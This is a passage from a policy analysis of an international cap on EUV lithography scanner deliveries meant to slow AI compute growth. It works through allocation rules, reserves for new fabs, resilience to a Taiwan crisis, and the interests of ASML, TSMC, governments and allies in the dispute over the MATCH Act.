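A guaranteed national minimum would help E by giving W five units. The other states would share the remaining 55, so X would fall from 28.5 to 26.1, Z from 24 to 22 and Y from 7.5 to 6.9. W's government could plan around its five units for years, which is valuable because a fab takes so long to build.

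But every country would want a minimum. Ten more countries with five units each would take 50 of the 60. Germany would collect 25 entitlements in five years without a fab that could use them, and would waste or sell them. States could avoid this by giving the minimum only to countries with a fab nearly ready for scanners. The minimum would then work much like a reserve, except that each country would still have a right to its share no matter how many others applied.

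### Why splitting a reserve evenly works badly

A new-site reserve takes some units out of the cap before states divide the rest. With a reserve of six, 54 units remain, so A gets 27, B 13.5, C 8.1 and D 5.4. If the reserve then goes to A, B and E in proportion to their requests, A gets three more and B gets 1.5, which brings them back to the 30 and 15 they would have had without a reserve.

All of E's 1.5 scanners therefore come from C, which gives up 0.9, and D, which gives up 0.6. The two largest chipmakers make no net contribution, because they also apply to the reserve they help to fund. This seems unfair to C and D, and it helps E very little, since 1.5 scanners are too few to run a fab.

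Giving the reserve to one fab at a time would work better. Suppose the same three requests stand for several years, no new ones arrive and unused scanners carry over. In the first year E gets five of the six. In the second year seven are available and B gets five. By the fourth year 14 have built up, and A gets ten.

| Fab | Has all its scanners under a split by request | Has all its scanners under a queue |
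|---|---|---|
| E (5) | Year 4 | Year 1 |
| B (5) | Year 4 | Year 2 |
| A (10) | Year 4 | Year 4 |

No fab is finished later under the queue than under the split, and two are finished much sooner. But A gives up the three scanners a year it would have received in the meantime, which would be a real loss if it could start production with a partly equipped fab.

In the third year, when eight units are saved for A, states could lend them to C and D and deduct them from those firms' shares the following year. ASML would then not have to leave production slots empty.

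A reasonable order for the queue would put firms with few or no scanners first and then rank projects by readiness. Serving the smallest request first would encourage A to describe its ten-scanner fab as two fabs of five, and a steady stream of small projects could delay a large one indefinitely. Ordering fabs only by the date their clean rooms are ready would get scanners into use quickly but favour experienced builders such as TSMC.

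A fab's scanners can also arrive in several batches, as long as the first is large enough for the fab to start selling chips. Rapidus could begin with three scanners and add seven as production grew.

A reserve of six scanners a year might be enough if established firms supplied their own new fabs. After three years it would have 18 scanners. Rapidus would need about ten, leaving about eight for one more small entrant or for a start on TeraFab. If the reserve also had to equip the third Arizona fab, Kumamoto and Hiroshima, it would need about 32 in total. Free relocation for established firms and a small reserve for newcomers therefore work better together than either does alone.

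### How newcomers flooded the EU's HFC reserve

The EU's experience with HFC quotas shows how a reserve can fail. Under a 2014 regulation, most of the yearly quota went to companies with a sales record. The formula set aside 11 percent for companies without one and for established companies that wanted more. Applicants only had to be registered and declare how much they wanted.

The formula first divided the reserve into equal slices, and nobody got more than one slice until every applicant had been served. If the reserve is 11 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, each slice is 110,000 tonnes with 100 applicants and 11,000 tonnes with 1,000. The smaller slice allows a company to import about eight tonnes of R-134a, a refrigerant long used in car air conditioning.

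The number of companies with quotas grew from a few hundred in 2015 to well over a thousand by the end of the decade. HFC prices had risen sharply as the cap tightened, so even a small quota was valuable, and anyone who registered several companies could claim a quota for each. Newcomers could also build a longer-term claim, because every three years the European Commission recalculated companies' baselines from their recent sales.

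The EU tightened the rules in two steps. In 2019 the Commission began to treat companies with the same ultimate owner as a single applicant. A new regulation in 2024 required applicants to have three years' experience in trading chemicals or servicing cooling equipment, and added the charge for quotas.

A scanner reserve would attract far fewer applicants, since almost no companies can build an advanced fab. But a place in the queue would be worth much more. At $150 million per entitlement, a place for five scanners would be worth $750 million. If places could be resold, a company could buy land, hire an architect, apply, and then sell its place without building anything.

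States should therefore ask for evidence that is hard to fake, such as a finished building, a power contract and working test chips. Companies under common ownership should count as one applicant. Applicants should not be able to sell reserved entitlements, and they would still forfeit any they do not use.

Strict conditions make entry difficult for honest newcomers. Banks may not lend for a building until a company can show that it will get scanners, and under these rules it cannot get scanners until it has a building. Rapidus could build first because it had government money, but a private company might not be able to. A provisional place in the queue would help. The company would receive it when construction began and lose it if it missed published deadlines for the clean room and test chips.

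### Resilience against a Taiwan crisis

The best public argument for favouring new sites is that so much advanced chipmaking is in Taiwan. A blockade, a war or a severe earthquake could stop production there for months or years, and under a cap the lost scanners would take longer to replace. In the invented world, X's fabs have 190 of the 400 scanners. At 60 deliveries a year, replacing those 190 would take more than three years even if nobody else received any.

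Relocation would reduce this risk gradually. If each entitlement were used in the country where existing scanners earned it, X would have 475 of the world's 1,000 scanners after ten years. If A instead sent ten of its scanners to Y every year, X would have 390. A disaster in X would then spare 85 more scanners, enough to make chips for about 24 gigawatts of AI data centres a year or for a very large number of phones, cars and medical devices.

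Real plans would also leave much of the risk in place. Once TSMC has finished its announced fabs, about 30 percent of its capacity for 2-nanometre and more advanced chips will be in Arizona, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona*. Nearly all the rest will presumably be in Taiwan. Advanced processors also need packaging, which joins logic and memory into one component. TSMC began early work on its first Arizona packaging plant only in 2026. Until that plant is running, losing Taiwan could leave Arizona with finished wafers and few places to package them.

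Resilience also costs money. TSMC expects the start-up of its overseas fabs to lower its gross margin by three to four percentage points over the next several years, which would be $1.4–1.9 billion a quarter on its third-quarter 2026 revenue of $46.7 billion. Some people in Taiwan also fear that allies will have less reason to defend the island once they can get advanced chips elsewhere. If these people are right, moving scanners abroad would make a crisis more likely, even though it would reduce the damage a crisis would cause.

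### The risk that a state builds up and withdraws

Scher and colleagues worry about the opposite danger, that a state will receive equipment under an agreement and then withdraw. This is a real risk because a scanner keeps working after its owner's government leaves the agreement. If W received five scanners a year for E, it would have 25 after five years. At Patel's rate, and with the right mix of logic and memory, those could make the chips for about 7 gigawatts of AI data centres a year.

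But Y, which loosely resembles the United States, is a much greater concern than W. If A sends ten scanners a year to Y, B sends five and D keeps its six there, Y goes from 50 scanners to 260 in ten years, compared with 125 without relocation. Relocation protects the world against a disaster in X, but it also roughly doubles the number of scanners Y could keep if it withdrew.

The two arguments conflict most directly over how independent a new site should be. The City of Phoenix welcomes Arizona's future as an "independent leading-edge semiconductor manufacturing cluster". Independence would keep the fabs running if they lost contact with Taiwan, but it would also keep them running if the United States left the agreement. A fab that has to send its wafers abroad for packaging is less useful in both situations.

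States could try to get most of the resilience without giving any one country a complete supply chain, for example by favouring logic in one new location, memory in another and packaging in a third. This would protect against the loss of one country if each step also existed in at least one other. But the split would be hard to negotiate, and Japan's plans already combine logic in Hokkaido and Kumamoto with memory in Hiroshima.

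The other members could put some pressure on a state that withdrew. They could stop deliveries as soon as it gave notice, and ASML could stop servicing the state's existing scanners. Scher and colleagues also provide for export controls, sanctions and, if necessary, disruption of a dangerous AI project. These threats would work better against Japan or Germany than against the United States, which makes the light sources ASML needs for every new EUV scanner.

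The fear that a state will withdraw is therefore a weak reason to refuse Rapidus its first ten scanners, but a stronger reason to limit how fast the largest states can build up. It would make sense for conditions to increase with the number of scanners in a country. A state with ten might only have to register them and admit inspectors. One with more than 100 might also have to give long notice before withdrawing and keep its chip-tracking system open to the other members during that period.

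## Who gains, who loses and who would support a cap

No single way of dividing the 60 scanners suits every chipmaker in the invented case. Each cell in the table below shows how many scanners a firm gets in the first year and, in brackets, what they are worth to the firm after it pays for them, in billions of dollars. The values in brackets are based on the firms' auction bids and ASML's list price of $200 million per scanner.

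| Firm | No cap | Installed base | Orders | Auction | Reserve of 6, rest by installed base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 (10.5) | 30 (8.3) | 24.5 (7.4) | 35 (3.8) | 30 (8.3) |
| B | 30 (4.5) | 15 (3.0) | 16.4 (3.1) | 10 (1.0) | 15 (3.0) |
| C | 20 (3.3) | 9 (1.8) | 10.9 (2.2) | 15 (0.8) | 8.1 (1.6) |
| D | 10 (1.2) | 6 (0.7) | 5.5 (0.7) | 0 (0) | 5.4 (0.6) |
| E | 5 (0.4) | 0 (0) | 2.7 (0.2) | 0 (0) | 1.5 (0.1) |

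A wins the most scanners in the auction, but because it has to pay for them, it keeps less than half the value it would get from free entitlements allocated by installed base. C also keeps less than half, for the same reason. All five chipmakers would therefore oppose an auction, including the three that win scanners in it.

A firm's view of a cap depends on what it sees as the alternative. If the alternative is no cap, every firm has a reason to object, because each would get fewer scanners under a cap. If a cap seems certain, firms will argue over the allocation rule instead, with A and D preferring installed base and B, C and E preferring orders. If the alternative is harsher, such as the draft treaty's halt to AI chip production at fabs that inspectors cannot track, firms may prefer a cap on deliveries.

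### The price at which ASML breaks even

A cap would cost ASML the gross profit on the scanners it could not sell. To make up for that, it would have to raise the price of the others by

gross margin × scanners lost / scanners still sold

ASML's gross margin was 57.5 percent in the third quarter of 2026 (Nordqvist, 2026, *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*). If ASML lost 50 scanner sales and still sold 60, it would have to raise its price by 0.575 × 50/60, or 48 percent, to keep its gross profit unchanged. The price would go from $200 million to $296 million, still well below the $350 million at which the auction clears.

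The true figure may be higher. The margin covers everything ASML sells, and ASML says a better mix of low-NA scanners helped raise it in 2025, so these scanners probably have higher margins than average. Some factory costs would also not fall with output. If ASML lost 70 percent of the price on each scanner it could no longer sell, it would need an increase of 58 percent.

The dollar amounts may be too low as well. MarketBeat reports that 48 EUV scanners brought in €11.6 billion in 2025, or €242 million each, although four of them were expensive high-NA machines.

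ASML would lose about $5.8 billion (roughly €5 billion) of gross profit a year if states froze its price, about as much as its net profit in its record third quarter. It would still have its income from machines already in place, which it reports was €8.2 billion in 2025, a quarter of its sales. But it would earn no service fees on scanners it had not delivered. ASML's support for a cap would depend much more on the rule for its prices than on who got the machines.

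### TSMC and the memory makers

Under grandfathering by installed base, A loses at most $2.25 billion compared with no cap. (The real loss would be smaller, because the bids assume chips are as scarce as a cap would make them.) But A also has 200 older scanners, and a cap would raise the price of the chips they print.

To cover the loss, each old scanner would have to earn about $11 million more in the year. At 590,000 exposures a year, that is $19 per exposure, or about $380 for a wafer that needs 20. If the wafer sells for $20,000, a rough figure for 3-nanometre logic, A would need a price increase of 2 percent, compared with 6 percent in the auction.

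Prices could easily rise by 2 percent. At the end of the year the world would have 460 scanners instead of 510, about 10 percent fewer. Even if customers bought 3 percent less for each 1 percent increase in price, that shortfall would raise prices by about 3 percent. A would also have 50 percent of the world's scanners instead of 48, because its rivals would give up proportionally more of their expansion.

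On these numbers, TSMC could earn more with a grandfathered cap than without one, but it would probably still oppose a cap at first. TSMC plans for growth, and KSL reports that in July it said it did not expect equipment supply to hold back its expansion. It would also have to worry that governments might lower the cap later, or regulate its prices once customers had no other supplier.

Memory makers have recently seen how profitable a shortage can be. Memory prices rose about 90 percent in the first quarter of 2026, according to CSIS. If C makes memory with five EUV exposures per wafer, it needs only about $200 more per wafer to cover its loss under grandfathering.

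A cap would protect SK Hynix and Micron from rivals less than it would protect TSMC. The Chinese memory maker CXMT works without EUV, so a cap would raise the price of its chips without limiting its output. SK Hynix and Micron might therefore support a cap only if governments also restricted DUV sales to China.

### Intel, Rapidus and TeraFab

Intel could pick up customers that TSMC had to turn away, but only if it had spare scanners to serve them. A chipmaker with idle EUV capacity when the cap began would do especially well. One already running at full capacity would need new machines and might get few or none. In the table, D wants ten scanners but gets five or six under the free rules and none in the auction.

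A newcomer has no old scanners, so higher chip prices would not make up for the scanners it did not get. *ASML capacity upgrade soothes AI chip bottleneck fears* (Sterling and Vifflin, 2026) reports that ASML's current expansion plans already allow for TeraFab's needs, so TeraFab also has more to lose than its lack of a fab suggests.

E would still be the cheapest chipmaker to win over. If the reserve served one fab at a time, E would get all five of its scanners in the first year and be as well off as without a cap. That would cost A about $450 million and B about $150 million. But Rapidus would probably want to know what it would get after the first year. With five of the world's 460 scanners, E would be entitled to only about 0.6 of a scanner a year under an updated baseline, and it might want to build a second fab.

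### AI companies and other chip buyers

AI companies have far more at stake than ASML. The 50 missing scanners could have supplied 14 gigawatts of data centres each year, or about $700 billion of investment at Patel's figure of $50 billion per gigawatt. Even if the real effect were much smaller, AI companies, cloud companies and their suppliers would have a strong reason to lobby against a cap.

The largest cloud companies would have mixed feelings about a cap. CSIS reports that they have long-term agreements giving them priority access to memory at stable prices. They also already own a large number of AI chips, and a cap would make those chips more valuable and make it harder for new companies to compete with them. Nvidia would have fewer chips to sell but would get a higher price for each, as ASML would with its scanners.

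Makers of phones and laptops would lose under every allocation rule because AI companies can outbid them. Carmakers would be hurt less directly because they mostly buy chips that DUV machines can print. Ordinary buyers would pay a little more for many products, so each would have little reason to organise against a cap.

### Have incumbents welcomed limits before?

In 1981 Japan agreed to limit its car exports to the United States to 1.68 million a year, down from about 1.8 million in 1980. American carmakers were losing billions, and Congress was considering a stricter quota. Japan's trade ministry divided the total among companies mainly by past exports, which held back newer exporters such as Suzuki and Isuzu.

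Japanese companies raised their prices and shipped larger, better-equipped cars. The economists Steven Berry, James Levinsohn and Ariel Pakes estimated in 1999 that the restraint had raised American carmakers' profits by roughly $10 billion in total. It had little effect on Japanese carmakers' profits because higher prices roughly offset lost sales. When the United States stopped asking for a limit in 1985, Japan kept one, at 2.3 million cars, partly to head off new demands from Congress.

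The clearest winners were therefore companies the limit did not cover. Under a scanner cap, the closest equivalents would be Chinese chipmakers that use DUV. TSMC would be better off than Toyota was, because it could keep running its existing scanners at full speed and sell the chips for more.

The more famous example is the chemical company DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. After years of opposing regulation, it began supporting an international limit in September 1986, and in March 1988 it promised to stop making CFCs.

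DuPont probably supported an international limit on CFCs partly for the reason usually given, that it expected to profit from selling more expensive substitutes. But it had cut back its research on substitutes in the early 1980s and had none ready to replace most CFCs in 1986. It also feared a US law that would bind American producers but not their European competitors, and an international limit would remove that disadvantage. The growing evidence of ozone loss explains DuPont's 1988 decision to stop making CFCs better than profit does.

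ASML would have much more reason to resist a cap than DuPont had to resist limits on CFCs. CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of DuPont's sales, while EUV scanners brought in 35 percent of ASML's in 2025, and ASML has no other product that could replace them.

The claim that incumbents welcome output limits is therefore only partly right. Japan's carmakers and DuPont accepted a limit when they expected something worse, and some firms then had little trouble operating under it. Governments also did not always let producers keep the gains. From 1990, the United States taxed CFCs, partly to collect the windfall from rising prices.

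### Who could block a cap

ASML depends on Dutch export licences, American light sources, and mirrors from Zeiss and lasers from Trumpf, both in Germany. The number of EUV scanners it can deliver is therefore

the smallest of the numbers that Dutch licences, American parts and German parts allow

Any of these three governments could tighten a cap on its own, but loosening it would take all three. A government that wanted to defeat a cap would have to persuade or threaten the other two.

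| Government | What it controls | How it could obstruct a cap |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Export licences | Refuse to hold ASML to the limit |
| United States | Light sources and other components | Withhold parts until its own fabs get more scanners |
| Germany | Mirrors and lasers | Withhold parts, or demand compensation for lost orders |
| Taiwan | Most advanced AI logic | Refuse inspectors or restrict chip exports |
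| South Korea | Most high-bandwidth memory | Refuse inspectors or restrict memory exports |
| Japan | Coating machines and chemicals | Hold up supplies that new scanners need |
| China | Its own machines and critical minerals | Build outside the cap and retaliate against members |

The Netherlands has the strongest position, because a cap needs its active help every year. The United States could in theory impose a cap alone by releasing only 60 light sources a year, though the other governments would surely object.

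Germany's interests differ from those of the Netherlands. If ASML sold fewer scanners at a higher price, its profits might hold up while its German suppliers, Zeiss and Trumpf, lost orders. Germany would want ASML to share any price increase with them.

Taiwan and South Korea cannot make ASML build more scanners, but they could respond to a cap by restricting exports, which would do serious economic harm to everyone else. CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025) treats South Korea's hold on high-bandwidth memory as a chokepoint comparable to Germany's hold on optics. Export restrictions would hurt their own chipmakers first, though, so the threat is more believable as a way to get better terms than to stop a cap.

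Japan has power that is easy to overlook, because its company Tokyo Electron makes nearly all the machines that coat wafers with light-sensitive film for EUV scanners, and a scanner is of little use without one. Japan is also the leading producer of ultrapure dichlorosilane, a chemical used to add thin films to chips, according to *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against its exports* (Chan and Yamaguchi, 2026). The article also reports that China began applying pressure in September by demanding cash deposits of up to 99.2 percent from companies importing the chemical from Japan.

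China could do little to replace ASML's EUV scanners soon. CNAS reports that China's EUV prototype will not be commercially viable before 2030. China also makes few DUV machines. It aims to produce about five immersion machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, compared with the 95 DUV machines it imported in 2025, according to TrendForce's *U.S. May Push Near-Total ASML China Ban on DUV Sales and Servicing* (2026). But China could weaken a cap long before 2030 by threatening those who join it. CSIS notes that in April 2026 China combined its export controls and anti-sanctions rules into one legal framework, which would make retaliation easier.

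### How allies reacted to the MATCH Act

The current dispute over the US Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) is the best evidence of how allies might react if the United States tried to impose a cap. The act would give allied governments 150 days to match US restrictions on selling chipmaking equipment to China and servicing it there, and officials could extend the deadline once by up to 90 days. If an ally still refused, the US Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to that ally's equipment.

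The bill would regulate foreign machines through their parts. It covers products with any amount of American content and would let the department restrict how foreign companies use essential components, such as ASML's light sources. It concerns sales to China and a few other countries, so it would not authorise a worldwide cap, but the same method could enforce one.

The Dutch government has opposed the bill since at least June. Its foreign ministry called such measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the restrictions went much too far and that the cabinet was preparing in case the bill passed (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). The Dutch parliament then wrote to Congress, arguing that the bill could damage the technological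 lead it was meant to protect (The Hague Insider, 2026, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*).

Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed" and offered closer coordination on an equal footing. Zeiss warned that the measures would burden European companies disproportionately.

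Some of these reports come from Chinese state media, which have an interest in showing a split between the United States and its allies. The headline of People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) makes that interest fairly plain. But Dutch outlets report the same position.

The pressure may be having some effect. Sjoerdsma told parliament that the bill's supporters had made it much more likely to pass by attaching it to the annual US defence bill, according to Xinhua's *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026). But in December, Senator Ruben Gallego said the export control bill was too broad and might be delayed until next year, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reports.

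The allies' main complaint is about who decides. The Netherlands restricted sales to China partly because of American pressure, but it did so under its own law and without a public deadline. This suggests the Dutch government could accept a negotiated cap, though it would resist one written in Washington.

ASML also has a financial stake, because China is a large market for it. CNAS acknowledges that allied toolmakers would bear the losses from tighter controls while American chipmakers and AI companies gained from weaker Chinese competition, but argues that allies should accept this. A worldwide cap would spread the losses differently because it would also limit American fabs. Dutch officials would therefore find a cap easier to defend than tighter controls on China, but American officials would be harder to persuade.

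The US government might also struggle to negotiate a cap. CSIS reports that the agency in charge of export controls has lost experienced negotiators and cut back its contacts with foreign governments.

### What governments say about limiting AI

None of the governments that would have to agree to a cap appears to have proposed slowing the growth of AI computing power. CSIS describes accelerating and exporting advanced AI as a core American goal. In September 2025 a White House official told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. The MATCH Act has sponsors from both parties, but it aims to limit a rival's AI. Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer And Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* presents it as a way to stop adversaries from buying equipment they cannot build themselves.

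The European Commission wants to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within seven years, according to CSIS. In 2025 South Korea's government set out to make the country one of the world's top three AI powers, and Japan passed a law to promote AI. China proposed a world AI cooperation organisation in July 2025, but the proposal combined common rules with faster development and wider access.

A cap would therefore require several governments to change their policies substantially at the same time. The interests described here would matter mainly after that, when governments that had decided to slow AI were looking for terms they could all accept.

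### Side payments, guaranteed chips and a gradual start

Even an auction would not raise enough to compensate everyone. In the invented case, the five chipmakers lose up to $14.4 billion compared with no cap, and ASML loses another $5.8 billion if it must keep its price at $200 million. The auction raises $9 billion, so if governments gave it all back, the industry would still be $11.1 billion short. Higher chip prices could cover much of the gap, at the expense of chip buyers.

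Governments could instead compensate only those whose support they needed most. Paying ASML in full would leave about $3.3 billion. Of that, $1.6 billion would cover D and E, which win nothing in the auction, and the rest could go to Zeiss, Trumpf and other suppliers.

Governments could get the same result for ASML without a subsidy by letting it raise its price to $296 million. Chipmakers would still pay $350 million per scanner, and governments would collect the remaining $54 million. A permitted price increase is probably easier to defend than an annual subsidy to one of Europe's most profitable companies.

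**Guaranteed chip supply** could win over governments that care more about running AI than about making chips. If W gave up E's five scanners, the other parties could promise it about 1.4 gigawatts of AI chips a year in return. The EU might also prefer chips to scanners, because it plans to build data centres and lacks new advanced fabs.

Such a promise would have to fix a price as well as a quantity, because a right to buy chips at the market price would be worth little under a cap. It would also have to hold during a political crisis. After the Dutch government took control of Nexperia in 2025, Chinese retaliation disrupted the company's chip supply so badly that Honda had to shut down plants in Mexico. A stockpile in the buyer's own country would be safer than a promise alone.

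Phasing in the cap would leave fewer losers needing compensation. For example, the cap could fall from 85 scanners in the first year to 75 in the second and 60 in the third, while chipmakers keep requesting 110 a year.

| Year | Cap | Requests left unfilled | Price increase ASML needs to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 25 | 17% |
| 2 | 75 | 35 | 27% |
| 3 | 60 | 50 | 48% |

ASML and its customers would have time to change their building plans, and few half-finished fabs would go without scanners. The drawback is that ASML would supply 40 more scanners over the three years than under a cap of 60 from the start, enough to make chips for about 11 gigawatts of AI data centres a year.

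### What each coalition would need

A coalition of Taiwan, South Korea and their chipmakers would need free entitlements, but its members would disagree about the baseline. Basing entitlements on orders instead of installed base would cost A about $0.9 billion and gain C about $0.4 billion, so Taiwan would prefer installed base and South Korea would prefer orders. Both might accept an average of the two, especially if C's government cared more about a quick agreement than about getting every scanner it could.

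The United States and Japan would need the scheme to provide for their new fabs. Free relocation of scanners would suit TSMC's sites in Arizona and Kumamoto, while Rapidus would need a reserve that served one fab at a time. Taiwan could probably tolerate the reserve, which is small, but would find relocation harder to accept.

The Netherlands, the United States and Germany could together enforce a cap without the consent of the other chipmaking countries. Of these coalitions, only this one could easily choose an auction, because it controls the supply of scanners and could use the revenue to compensate ASML and its suppliers. It would also provoke the most opposition, because Taiwan and South Korea, which make the chips the three governments need, would have to pay for scarcity that those governments had created.

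If the United States and China led a deal, as in the draft treaty, they would have to negotiate China's share of the scanners, or a supply of finished chips in its place, before a formula could divide the rest. They would also need Dutch licences to carry out the deal. After the fight over the MATCH Act, they would be unwise to present the Dutch government with a finished text.
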